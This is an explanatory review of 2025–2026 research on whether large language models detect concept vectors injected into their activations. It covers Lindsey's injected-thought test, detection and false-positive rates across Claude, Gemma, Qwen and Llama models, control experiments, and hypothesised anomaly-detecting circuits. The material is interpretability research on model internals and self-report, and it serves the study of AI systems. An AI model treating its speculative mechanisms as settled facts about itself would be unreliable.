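# How language models detect injected activations: candidate internal mechanisms

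## The injection experiment and what a mechanism must explain

Large language models compute each next word from activations, long lists of numbers that the network derives from the text so far. Researchers can change those numbers while a model runs without changing the text. Since 2025, several groups have done this and then asked the model whether it detects anything. Some models answer yes on a sizable share of the altered runs and almost never on the unaltered ones. Because the text is the same in both cases, the difference in the answers must come from the activations. Researchers have not yet established which computation turns an altered activation into a "yes", though they have traced parts of it in a few openly available models.

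Lindsey (2026) introduced the experiment on Anthropic's Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared online in 2025. Lindsey calls the ability "introspective awareness" and uses the term functionally, to mean that a model's report depends in the right way on an internal state. The study does not address whether the model has any experience.

### How a transformer carries information

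Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own column of computation. A single running vector climbs each column through a stack of layers, several dozen in a large model. This vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it, in two steps:

h ← h + attention(h)
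h ← h + MLP(h)

At the top of the last column, the model converts the vector into a score, called a logit, for every token it could write next. A higher logit means a higher probability. For a yes-or-no question, the relevant measure is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) operates on each column separately. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the residual stream, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds a fixed direction back to the stream, scaled by the result. The nonlinearity matters for detection because a purely linear layer cannot respond the same way to pushes in opposite directions.

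Attention heads move information between columns. A head computes a query, a key and a value, all short vectors, from each column. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the key of every position up to and including t. It turns those products into weights that add up to one, and writes the weighted average of the values into column t. A position's key thus helps determine how much of its value reaches column t. Later positions never influence earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay fixed once the model has computed them, and software stores and reuses them as the text grows. A column near the end of a prompt receives information from a column near the beginning only through these stored keys and values, either directly or through columns in between.

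A disturbance in one column can therefore affect a later answer by three routes. It can travel up its own column, if that column produces the answer. It can travel to other columns through attention. Or it can change a word the model writes, which the model then reads back as ordinary text.

### Concept vectors and injection

The disturbance is usually a concept vector, a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. Lindsey gives the model the request "Tell me about {word}" and records the residual stream at one layer, on the last token before the reply begins. The same recording for 100 baseline words (desks, gondolas, vinegar and so on) supplies an average to subtract:

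v(bread) = h("Tell me about bread") − average of h("Tell me about b") over the baseline words b

The subtraction removes what all such requests have in common and leaves roughly what is particular to bread. Adding enough of the vector makes the model talk about bread, which is evidence that the vector represents bread, but Lindsey concedes that such vectors may carry other meanings too. The recording also comes from just before the model speaks about the word, so the vector may contain something like a plan to say it.

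To inject the concept, the experimenter picks a layer, some token positions and a strength α, and replaces the residual stream there:

h ← h + αv

The layers above that one then run as usual on the altered vector. This is activation steering, an established way of changing what a model writes. The injection experiment is new in that it also asks the model about the injection.

Values of α are not comparable between studies, because the studies scale the concept vector differently. Lindsey multiplies the difference between two activations by α without rescaling it first, so the size of the injection at α = 4 depends on the word and the layer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) first scale the vector to length one, then multiply it by α and by the median length of the residual stream at that layer. Their α = 4 therefore gives a vector four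 times as long as a typical activation.

### Lindsey's injected-thought test

The prompt opens with a researcher who says they can access the model's internals and inject "thoughts" into its "mind". The researcher explains that half of the trials will contain a thought about a specific word and half will be controls. The model agrees in one word. The researcher then starts trial 1 by asking, "Do you detect an injected thought?" and, if so, what the thought is about.

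On injection trials, the vector is added from the blank line just before "Trial 1" through every later position, including the tokens of the model's own answer. This limits what the experiment can show about mechanism. The position that produces the first word of the answer already contains the concept vector, so the network could in principle compute "yes" there without using information from earlier tokens. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) removed this possibility by injecting only into an earlier turn and switching the vector off before the model answered, so that only the stored keys and values could carry its effect to the answer.

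Lindsey ran 50 trials for each combination of model, layer and strength, using strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers. To count as a success, an answer had to be coherent, affirm an injected thought and then name the right concept. An answer failed if the model denied any injection, mentioned its usual thoughts about bread, and then corrected itself to say that bread must be the injected thought. An answer also failed if it began with the word "bread". The order matters because of the third route above, in which the model writes the word first and can then infer from its own text that something is unusual.

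Under this rule, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The production models made no false claims in 100 trials without injection. Other Claude models did worse, and their general capability did not predict their scores well.

The grading rule implements one of four criteria that Lindsey sets for introspective awareness:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is true.
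- Grounding: the description depends causally on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description.
- Internality: the causal path runs inside the network and does not pass through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the network first represents the fact that it is in the state, and the report derives from that representation.

Injection works well for testing the first two criteria, since the experimenter knows which concept was injected and can swap it for another. The fourth is harder to test. Suppose someone stimulates a model toward the word "love" and asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about", and the stimulation supplies the last word. The answer is accurate, grounded and internal, but the network need not have represented that it was having a thought about love. Asking whether there is an injected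 thought at all is meant to rule this out, because the vector does not promote the word "yes". Lindsey treats this as only indirect evidence and does not claim to have demonstrated the fourth criterion directly. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) raise the same problem in *Can LLMs Introspect?* They accept that models detect injections accurately, but ask whether the network represents its own state or merely responds to irregularity and reports that.

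### Detection, identification and the rates since 2025

A success in Lindsey's sense bundles two abilities. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, separate them with four rates, which other studies use in much the same form:

- Detection rate: the share of injection trials on which the model reports an injection, whatever it says the content is.
- False positive rate: the share of trials without injection on which it reports one.
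- Introspection rate: the share of injection trials on which it reports an injection and names the concept correctly.
- Forced identification rate: the share of injection trials on which it names the concept after the experimenters have written the start of its answer for it, up to "The thought is about".

The rate of reported injections on injection trials has to be compared with the rate on control trials. Before any training as an assistant, Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, reports an injection on around 40% of injection trials and 42.3% of control trials, so its reports do not distinguish between the two. The last rate measures whether the concept is available to the model's output when the model does not have to decide whether to say "yes".

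Lindsey's 20% is an introspection rate for two models from 2025. Work in 2026 has mostly used open-weight models, and its figures vary widely with the setup. Macar and colleagues ran nearly the same prompt as Lindsey on the assistant version of Gemma 3 27B. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which reported 0.3% of injections by default and 39.9% when the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six vision-language models, including the small Qwen3-VL-8B. A Qwen2.5-32B that Rivera and Africa fine-tuned to detect injections is at the high end, according to results cited by Macar and colleagues.

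| Model and setting | Reports an injection | False positives | Reports it and names the concept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, best layer and strength (Lindsey) | not given separately | 0 in 100 trials | about 20% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 37, strength 2 (Macar and colleagues) | 10.8% | 0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, layer 37, strength 4 (Macar and colleagues) | 39.0% | 0% | not given in figures |
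| Qwen 32B with the informative document (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues) | 39.9% | up 0.6 points from the default prompt | measured in another way |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (*Did I See It or Think It?*) | 61% | none | 3.3% (naming alone) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, fine-tuned to detect steering (cited by Macar and colleagues) | 95.5% | 0% | 71.2% (naming alone) |

Results from the fine-tuned model are a different kind of evidence from the rest because, as Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel point out, training on the task may have given it a mechanism that ordinary models lack.

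Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, compared eight open-weight models' self-reports under real and sham interventions while the models worked on standard benchmark questions. No model did better than the sham control. Some models' data was incomplete because some of their answers could not be parsed, but the complete comparisons showed no effect either. Results were better on narrower tasks. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, tested six small and mid-sized models from the Llama and Gemma 4 families. Every model above one billion parameters beat chance, and accuracy at comparing injection strengths rose from about 85% in the smallest Gemma to about 95% in the largest. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reran a year's worth of these setups on many models and called the overall results "fairly messy". Shiller adds that the most plausible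 candidates for real introspection are inside the leading companies, where outsiders cannot test them directly.

### Why detection is the harder half

A model needs no special mechanism to name an injected concept. Adding a "bread" direction to a late layer raises the logit of "bread", because the direction has that effect in ordinary use. If the model has just written "the thought is about", it will often continue with "bread".

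The word "yes" has no such link to the vector. Vectors for bread, volcanoes and secrecy point in different directions, but all of them would have to lead to "yes", and their absence to "no". The network also cannot compare its activations with those from a clean run, the pass over the same text without the injection. It has only the disturbed activations and whatever it can infer about what they should have been. Unless the vectors push every answer toward "yes", some part of the network must compute a function of its state that gives similar results for many unrelated disturbances.

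In practice, a model can also detect injections without being able to name the concept, or the reverse. The starkest case is Qwen3-VL-8B, which reports most injections but can name almost none of the injected concepts. It names the concept less often than under steering alone (3.3% against 8.7%), so its detection is unlikely to depend on first recognizing the concept. Gemma 3 27B shows the opposite gap. In one experiment by Macar and colleagues on 100 concepts, it reported the injection on 39.5% of trials, but named the concept on 57.7% when the "yes" was supplied for it. On many trials, then, the model could name the concept but still denied that anything had happened.

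### What any account has to fit

A mechanism must explain how a low false positive rate coexists with a substantial detection rate across rewordings of the prompt, since a model that always said "no" would also have a low false positive rate. The combination suggests that the model answers "no" by default and that an injection must overcome this default. Any detector must also be selective, because activations vary a great deal between harmless prompts, and a mechanism that responded to every unusual vector would raise frequent false alarms.

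Concepts differ widely in how often the model reports them. For Claude Opus 4.1, abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal" worked best, though Lindsey found some successes in every category, including famous people and verbs. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B and found detection rates from 0% for "monuments" to 97% for "trees". They divided the set at a detection rate of 32%, which gave 242 success concepts and 258 failure concepts. They picked this threshold because it made the two groups easiest to tell apart from their vectors, so the near-even split is not evidence of a natural boundary. The groups' average detection rates are 66.1% and 8.8%. A linear regression on the concept vectors accounts for 44.4% of the variance in detection, so the direction of the injected vector matters.

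The size of the injected vector alone does not explain detection either. Opus 4.1 reported none of Lindsey's random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and then it reported only 9 of 100. Qwen3-VL-8B reported 9% of random injections, compared with 61% of concept injections. But Lindsey also found that the negative of a concept vector, at strength 4, triggered reports about as well as the vector itself. Nobody knows what the negative of a "bread" vector represents in a model, and the words Opus 4.1 offered for such injections followed no pattern. The mechanism therefore responds to some directions more than others, but does not require a direction to have any particular meaning.

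Success also depends on the layer and strength of the injection. Opus 4.1's success rate peaks sharply about two-thirds of the way through the network, and strengths 2 and 4 work best. At high strengths its answers become incoherent, and injections in very late layers can make it mention the concept without reporting an injection. The best single layer in Gemma 3 27B is 37 of 62, which is proportionally a little earlier. Poor results at a layer are hard to interpret because Lindsey takes each concept vector from the same layer that receives it. The network may represent the concept poorly there, or too few later layers may remain to process the disturbance. The best layer also depends on the task, so testing only one layer can understate a model's ability. Rubin and colleagues asked OLMo 3 32B, a fully open model, which of nine numbered sentences had received an injection. It answered correctly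 89.6% of the time with the injection at layer 0 and only 37.7% with the same relative strength at layer 6, compared with 11.1% for guessing.

Finally, a convincing account should explain why the mechanism developed. Neither the Claude models that Lindsey tested nor ordinary open-weight models were trained with injections, so any mechanism they have must have developed because it was useful for something else, such as predicting text or answering questions as an assistant.

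Three families of hypothesis compete to fit these facts:

- The network compares its activations with what the context would predict, and a large mismatch turns the answer to "yes".
- Attention heads at the answering position draw on the stored keys and values of earlier tokens, which an injection has altered, and the answer depends on what they retrieve.
- There is no general detector, only several narrow circuits that each serve one task, such as reporting an injected thought or disowning a word that someone else wrote into the model's reply.

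Lindsey favors the last reading as the most prosaic. It concerns how many mechanisms there are, while the other two concern how a mechanism works, so it is compatible with either. The mechanism needed also depends on the experiment, so Lindsey's results and those of *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) don't refute each other. In Lindsey's test, the vector is present in the answering column, so a comparison inside that column could suffice. The 2026 study instead injects the vector at one of ten token positions and asks the model which one. The model can answer only by moving information between columns, and the study finds small groups of attention heads that influence the answer.

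### Patching, ablation and transcoder features

To find which parts of a network produce an answer, researchers intervene a second time. In the basic method, activation patching, they run the same text with and without the injection, save a component's output from one run, and substitute it for that component's output in the other.

In an example with invented numbers, the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit is −3 in the clean run and +1 in the injected run. If those are the only two possible answers, the chance of "Yes" is about 5% in the clean run and 73% in the injected run. The experimenter then repeats the clean run, but replaces the MLP's output at layer 45 with the one saved from the injected run and lets the later layers compute from there. The difference is now −1, a 27% chance of "Yes". The replacement covers 2 of the 4 points between the two runs, so the layer 45 MLP is sufficient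 for half of the effect.

To test necessity, the experimenter patches in the other direction, putting the clean output of the same MLP into the injected run. The difference falls from +1 to 0, which removes only a quarter of the effect. The two directions can give different fractions, a half and a quarter, because other components may carry the same signal and compensate for the loss, or because later layers may respond nonlinearly to the sum of many inputs, so that the last bit of evidence has less effect than the first.

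Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest version sets the component's output to zero, which can damage the network in ways unrelated to the question. For MLP layers, Macar and colleagues instead replace the output in the injected run with its average over runs without injection. This removes the layer's response to the injection while preserving its usual contribution.

An MLP layer is a coarse unit of analysis because it has thousands of neurons, and single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things. A transcoder is a second, wider network that researchers train to reproduce the output of one MLP layer from the same input, using only a few active units at a time. These units, called transcoder features, are usually easier to interpret. For example, one might be active on geological terms and another on the words before a negative answer. Each feature has an activation,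 which is a single number, and a decoder direction d. The feature multiplies d by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream.

This gives a way to intervene on one feature without disturbing the rest. If its current activation is F and the experimenter wants it to be T, the correction is

(T − F) · d

added to the output of the real MLP. With T set to the feature's value in the clean run, the correction ablates its response to the injection. With T taken from the injected run and the correction applied to a clean one, it is a patch. The transcoder only imitates the MLP, and imperfectly, so its features may divide up the layer's work in a way that the layer itself does not. The intervention acts on the original model all the same, and a change in the model's answer is a real effect of that direction even where the label on the feature is wrong.

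## Explanations that need no detector

Patching and ablation can locate the components that turn an injection into a "yes", but they can't show that those components detect anything, because an injected vector might produce a "yes" without being detected. It might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. If the injected concept is bread, it might make the model so inclined to talk about bread that it says "yes" in order to start. Some concept vectors might also happen to point in a direction that favors "yes". Researchers have tested all of these possibilities, and the results depend heavily on the model.

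### A general push toward "yes"

If injection makes a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, it should do so even when the question has nothing to do with injections. Lindsey tested this in Claude Opus 4.1 with 20 questions whose correct answer is no. Ten are factual ("Do penguins live at the North Pole?") and ten are about the model ("Do you get tired?"). Injecting the same concept vectors did not raise the rate of "yes" answers to these questions. High injection strengths made the answers incoherent, but strength 2, which Lindsey used for the main results, did not.

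Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, objected that this control is too weak, because answer rates hide changes in the logits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that injection adds 3 to the logit difference ("Yes" minus "No") on every question. A detection question that starts at −2 ends at +1, and the chance of "yes" rises from 12% to 73%. A factual question that starts at −10 ends at −7, and the chance of "yes" stays below 0.1%. Someone who counts only answers would conclude that the model detects injections, even though injection changed the logit difference by the same amount on both questions.

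Godet measured the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits directly in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model. The injected vector was the difference between the activations for a greeting in capitals and the same greeting in ordinary type. One question asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and the control asked whether it believed that 1+1=3. Injection raised the logit difference on both questions, with much the same pattern across layers and strengths. At intermediate strengths the model said "yes" to the injection question and "no" to the arithmetic one, so a control based on answer rates would have missed the shift toward "yes" on the arithmetic. Godet saw the same effect in Qwen and Llama models with as few as half a billion parameters. A commenter reran the test on two Gemma 2 models, with vectors made by Lindsey's method, and found that the curves for the two questions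 separated clearly for "sandwich" but much less clearly for "water".

*Detecting the Disturbance* (Hahami, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a general push. The researchers injected concept vectors at the tokens of one sentence in Llama 3.1 8B and asked whether the model had detected an injected thought there. They counted any rise in the logit difference above its no-injection baseline of −3.96 as a detection, and by this measure the model scored 97.3% at layer 0 and strength 5. They then repeated the injections with factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the same layer and strength, the detection question shifted by 3.19 logits and the factual questions by 3.22. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts correlated at 0.999, and the detection question shifted by an average of 0.01 logits less than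 the factual questions.

That leaves nothing for a detector to explain in this model's yes-or-no answers. The model was hardly reporting injections anyway, since a shift of 3.19 from −3.96 still leaves "no" ahead on average. Injections at layer 8 and above moved answers to both kinds of question slightly toward "no". But the same model does carry usable information about injections, as shown by two tasks where a uniform push toward "yes" can't help. When Hahami and colleagues injected two sentences at different strengths, the model picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time, against 50% for guessing. It could also locate an injected sentence among ten.

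Sridharan (2026), in *Introspection or entropy?*, ran the comparison on 14 open-weight models from five families, scoring each by its shift on the detection question minus its shift on factual questions. The average score was 0.013 logits, indistinguishable from zero, but individual scores varied widely in both directions. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen scored +4.14 and a 3-billion-parameter Llama scored +3.27, while OLMo-7B scored −2.79 and Qwen-32B scored −2.83. A uniform push toward "yes" can't produce either the positive or the negative scores.

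Sridharan's own explanation is compression, meaning that injection makes the model less certain and so shrinks a large logit difference of either sign toward zero. Consistent with this, questions that began with the most confident "no" moved furthest toward "yes". To distinguish compression from a push toward "yes", Sridharan inverted the questions, asking "Is the Earth round?" instead of "Is the Earth flat?" The correct answer is then "yes", which a push toward "yes" should strengthen and compression should weaken. The correct answer weakened strongly in Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, but Gemma-1B moved toward "yes". Results were even less consistent for the inverted detection question, "Was this a control trial (no injection)?" Compression fits better when each question is plotted separately by its starting logit difference.

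Strict compression shrinks the difference between "yes" and "no" toward zero without crossing it, so it can make "yes" at most as likely as "no". But Macar and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B reports 55 of 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials. In Godet's looser version, noise could push the difference past zero for some vectors but not others. If so, the same vectors should also scatter the answers to unrelated questions, so control questions remain the deciding test.

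In a reply to Sridharan's post, a member of Pearson-Vogel's team pointed out that the steering stayed on while the models answered, which adds noise at the position where the experimenter reads the logits.

### Controls in the largest open models

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, put Lindsey's 20 questions to Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 750 injection trials per question. They injected the ten concepts that each model detected most often. Without injection, Qwen answered "no" to 18 of the questions. Injection markedly raised the "yes" rate on only one of these, "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", where it reached 22.7%. The fruit question may be a special case, since Qwen's most common wrong guess about injected thoughts is "apple". Llama answered "no" to 19 questions without injection, and its "yes" rate rose markedly only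 on whether snakes have eyelids, where it reached 11.2%.

They also looked at the model's internal activations, as Godet had urged, using the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at earlier layers to see which words are most probable there. On detection trials where the model answered "no", injection often raised the ratio of the probability of "yes" to that of "no" in the middle layers 10- to 1,000-fold. On the factual questions, injection mostly lowered the ratio or left it unchanged. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that injection pushes the model toward "yes" regardless of the question.

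Control questions give a different result when they resemble the injection prompt. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials they would give it the sensation of having hands, then injected an ordinary concept vector and asked whether it had hands it could feel. At layer 30 and strength 6, it said "yes" 29% of the time. In the same format, they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind. Qwen said "yes" on 16.3% of coherent trials at that setting, and never without injection. Its detection rate for real injections at layer 30 was 53.9%, averaged over strengths. So injection pushes Qwen toward "yes" to a degree that depends on the experimental framing. This may account for a sizable part of the reported detections, though the rate of "yes" answers to these control questions never reached the detection rate at any layer where the controls were run.

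Lederman and Mahowald showed the models a transcript of the experiment with a different AI and asked whether that AI had received an injection. The transcript contains no evidence either way, but at many layers, models under injection said "yes" about the other AI as readily as about themselves. At some early layers, Qwen claimed injections in itself far more often. Lederman and Mahowald first took this as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state, but withdrew the argument after finding that prompt length affected the answers. The transcript prompt was much longer than the original prompt about Qwen, and when they wrote an equally long prompt about Qwen, it claimed injections in itself less often. Shortening the prompt about the other AI raised the rate of "yes" answers, although it often stayed below the rate for Qwen itself.

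The wording can produce reports even without an injection. Macar and colleagues found that the label "Trial 30" reliably makes Gemma 3 27B claim to detect apples. Their false positive rate of 0% holds for trial numbers 1 to 10.

### "Yes" as a pretext for naming the concept

Shiller raised a subtler possibility in a comment on Morris and Plunkett (2025), *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. A "bread" vector might give the model a tendency to bring up bread soon, and claiming an injected thought is a natural way to do it. Similarly, a playwright might stand to win $1,000 by working the word "aardvark" into a play that has a scene in which a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient feels anything. The easy solution is to have the patient say yes and describe an aardvark, which doesn't require the playwright to detect one.

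If so, detection should fall when the model has another way to mention the concept, or a reason not to mention it. Lindsey tested the first case by adding an instruction to the prompt that the model should talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials, close to its usual 20%. Macar and colleagues compared seven versions of the prompt on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3-235B, keeping the injections the same.

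| Version | What the prompt changes | Result in the two models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Gives an injection rate of 50% and asks the usual question | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites the model to discuss any concept if it detects nothing | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Skeptical | Gives a rate of 20% and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
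| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalizes mentioning any concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Requires a fixed "Detection: Yes/No" format | Detection suppressed in Gemma but not in Qwen |
| Hints | Describes injections as strong associations, on the tip of the tongue | More false positives and fewer detections |
| Unprompted | Leaves out injections and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | More false positives and fewer detections |

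The alternative and anti-reward versions test the pretext explanation directly, and it does poorly on both. I think the anti-reward result is the weaker evidence against it, because a tendency that a vector creates may persist despite a promised penalty.

The models' answers also count against the idea that a "yes" is a pretext for talking about the injected concept. A model can deny the injection and still bring up the concept. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 once denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". A model that says "yes" also often names a different concept. When Qwen3-235B claimed a detection and named a specific wrong concept, that concept was "apple" in 3,542 of 4,733 cases. Lederman and Mahowald also switched the vector off at the end of the prompt. For injections in the middle and later layers, Qwen then mentioned the injected concept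 much less often, but its detection rate barely changed.

### Alignment with a single "yes" direction

Gemma 3 27B may detect "trees" so much more often than "monuments" simply because some concept vectors contain more of a direction that favors affirmative answers. The obvious candidate is the mean-difference direction, which is the average vector of the success concepts minus the average vector of the failure concepts. With d for that direction scaled to length one, any concept vector v splits into two parts:

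v = (v · d) d + r

The projection is the part of v that lies along d, and the residual r is the rest. If d alone determined detection, swapping the projections of success and failure concepts would swap their detection rates, and swapping the residuals would leave the rates unchanged. Macar and colleagues made both swaps, taking each replacement part from a random concept in the other group.

| Injected vectors | Original | Projection swapped | Residual swapped |
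| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success concepts | 66.1% | 39.0% | 44.4% |
| Failure concepts | 8.8% | 34.2% | 32.8% |

Each swap covers 38% to 47% of the gap between the groups, so the direction matters, but the residual matters about as much. A swapped vector might behave oddly because it is an artificial mixture, but that alone would not lower one group's rate while raising the other's.

The residual mattered even more when Macar and colleagues repeated the swaps with the direction that best predicts detection rates in a linear regression. This test addresses the possible objection that the mean difference is the wrong direction to use. For success concepts, swapping the projection lowered detection from 65.3% to 49.6%, while swapping the residual lowered it to 31.6%.

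The mean-difference direction seems related to assertiveness. It promotes words such as "facts" and "knowledge" over "confused" and "ambiguous", and steering Gemma along it on ordinary prompts makes the answers more enthusiastic and less cautious. Part of the difference in detection between concepts may therefore come from some vectors making the model more likely to assert things in general. Other simple properties explain less. The length of a concept vector has a weak negative correlation with detection (−0.15). The strength with which the vector promotes the concept's own word correlates at 0.37, compared with 0.61 for the projection on d. Rotating failure vectors toward the directions that promote words did not help the model detect them.

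A second experiment tests linearity itself. Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected the difference A − B in some trials and its exact opposite, B − A, in others. Suppose the model says "yes" whenever a linear score is positive:

s(x) = w · x + b

Here x is the injected vector, w is the "yes" direction, and b is the score without injection. Because the model says "no" on control trials, b is negative. For opposite injections the w terms cancel:

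s(x) + s(−x) = 2b < 0

The two scores can't both be positive, so at most one of the two injections can produce a "yes". Adding more directions doesn't change this, because a sum of linear terms is also linear. Yet both injections triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of success concepts, compared with 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of failure concepts.

Some part of the network must therefore respond to pushes in either direction along the same line, as the gate features in Gemma's later layers do. The result does not rule out general confusion, which also would not depend on the sign of a disturbance. But confusion alone does not explain why differences between success concepts work in both directions seven times as often as differences between failure concepts.

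### Causal bypassing

These explanations are examples of a problem that Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. An intervention meant to change an internal state might produce an accurate report of that state without the state causing the report.

This objection clearly applies to naming the concept, as in Morris and Plunkett's example of a "bread" vector that simply makes the model talk about bread. They originally thought that it didn't apply to detection, since a vector for capital letters has nothing to do with the idea of receiving an injection. After Shiller's comment about the playwright, they added a note conceding that it might. Control experiments can rule out particular bypasses, such as a general push toward "yes", but they can't show that none remains. In Morris and Plunkett's view, certainty would require an intervention guaranteed to affect only the state in question and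 its consequences.

Sridharan tested whether the "yes" depends on what was injected. The models received a vector for one concept, such as "masquerades", while the question asked about a thought of "oceans". None of the 14 models moved significantly further toward "yes" when the question matched the injection. Sridharan concludes that the models do not represent their own state. The result does not establish this, because a detector that registers only that something is unusual would also respond the same way to matching and mismatched vectors. Lederman and Mahowald argue that the larger models have such a content-blind mechanism.

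The bypassing objection also depends on what counts as the state. If the state is the presence of a foreign vector in the residual stream, the injection can't bypass it, because all of the injection's effects come from that vector. But if the state is an internal representation that something is out of place, the vector could affect the answer without producing that representation. Settling this requires finding the representation inside the network or ruling it out.

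### Where the simple explanations hold

A general shift in the logits fully explains the yes-or-no results in Llama 3.1 8B and probably explains those in Godet's Mistral model. Sridharan's scores diverge too much for it to explain small models in general. A push that doesn't depend on the question fails to explain the results in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. In Qwen, a push that depends on how the experiment is framed explains part of the effect, and perhaps all of it at some layers. In Gemma 3 27B, alignment with one direction explains some of the variation between concepts but cannot explain detection as a whole. The pretext explanation fits neither Gemma nor Qwen well.

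Claude Opus 4.1 passed Lindsey's plain control questions and the test that gave it another way to express the concept. But those controls measured answer rates, so they don't rule out a hidden shift in the logits or the framing effect that the questions about hands and cows showed in Qwen.

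## Comparing activations with what the context predicts

If injection does not simply push a model toward "yes", some part of the network must respond to the injection itself. Lindsey suggests an anomaly detector, which responds when activations differ from the values expected in their context. This would explain how unrelated vectors can lead to the same answer. The suggestion leaves open what the expected values are, where the network gets them, and which differences trigger the detector.

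### A deviation and a threshold

Let x be the residual stream at some layer and position, and let μ(c) be the activation that the context c makes likely there. The hypothesis is that the network computes a score from the deviation,

s = g(x − μ(c))

and that a high score raises the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". An injection adds αv to x, and therefore to the deviation, as long as it leaves μ(c) alone.

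Without an injection, the deviation is small but rarely zero. The network can only estimate μ(c) from partial information, such as the earlier tokens, and ordinary text often contains words that are hard to predict from those tokens. The function g therefore has to filter out a lot of normal variation.

Lindsey points out that a single MLP layer could do the job if μ were a constant. A neuron can project x onto a direction w, subtract a fixed number, and output whatever remains above zero:

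max(0, w · x − b), with b = w · μ + θ

This neuron is active only when x exceeds the baseline along w by more than the margin θ. A second neuron with the signs reversed responds to deviations in the opposite direction. If each direction has such a pair and all the pairs add to the same output, the layer produces a signal that grows with the deviation and doesn't depend on which pair is active.

As Lindsey adds, the real mechanism must do more than this, because the normal activation depends on the prompt. For example, if w is a "bread" direction, the projection of x onto w might normally be 8 in a recipe and 0 in the instructions for a tax form, and an injection might add 4 (these numbers are invented).

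| Text | Injection | Projection | Expected | Deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipe | No | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Recipe | Yes | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| Tax form | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tax form | Yes | 4 | 0 | 4 |

A fixed threshold below 4 catches the injection into the tax form, but it also gives a false alarm on every clean recipe. A threshold above 8 avoids the false alarms but misses the injection. No fixed threshold on the projection sorts all four cases correctly, but a threshold of 2 on the deviation does.

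The comparison itself can still be simple. Suppose an earlier layer has written a number r into the stream that is 1 in recipes and 0 in tax forms. Then

max(0, w · x − 8r − 2)

is again a weighted sum with a cutoff, and one neuron can compute it. It outputs 2 for both injected cases and 0 for both clean ones. The extra work lies in computing r beforehand and in keeping it apart from the activation under test.

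Keeping them apart may be difficult, because a concept vector can include information about the context it came from. A "bread" vector comes from a request about bread, so it might also raise r. If it raises r by 0.3, the expected projection rises by 2.4, the deviation falls from 4 to 1.6, and the neuron stays inactive. The model could therefore report two concept vectors of equal length at very different rates.

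Lindsey's test does not show whether the baseline is fixed or depends on context. Its control trials all use nearly the same text, so a fixed baseline suited to that text would also give no false positives. A proper test needs contexts in which the concept is active without being injected, and two of the experiments below include such contexts.

### Where the expectation could come from

There are several candidate sources for μ(c), none of them confirmed so far. One is the text before the injection, which in Lindsey's test is the whole introduction to the experiment. Attention heads can carry information from this text into later columns, where it could help estimate what the activations should be.

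The expectation could also come from the model's own predictions. At each position a language model predicts the next token, and the activations behind that prediction remain available to later positions. In a different experiment, Claude disowns a word that someone else wrote into its reply, and Lindsey proposes that it uses these activations to do so. A model that has never encountered an injection might still develop such a mechanism, because tracking how likely the text has been so far helps it predict what comes next. But these predictions are about words, and an injection doesn't change any words. To detect one, the network would have to compare the predicted word with the activations that should represent it.

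A detector could also compare one component of the activation vector x with the rest of x, without a separate prediction from the context. Normal activations occupy only a small part of the available space because many of their components rise and fall together. For example, if a network nearly always represents food when it represents bread, a high value for bread without a high value for food would be unusual in any text.

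### Any deviation or only certain directions

The function g could measure the total length of the deviation, so that any large enough deviation would trigger it. It could also add up deviations along only a limited set of directions. Lindsey leans toward the limited set because Claude Opus 4.1 reports some concepts more often than others.

The two versions predict very different responses to random vectors. In a residual stream with 5,000 dimensions, a random vector's projection onto any direction chosen in advance is typically about 1/√5000 of its length, or 1.4%. A concept vector at 60 degrees to the same direction has a projection of half its length. The random vector would have to be about 35 times as long to produce the same deviation along that direction. A detector with a limited set of directions would therefore mostly miss random vectors, unlike a detector that measures total length.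 Opus 4.1 rarely reported Lindsey's random vectors, even when they were large, which fits the limited version better.

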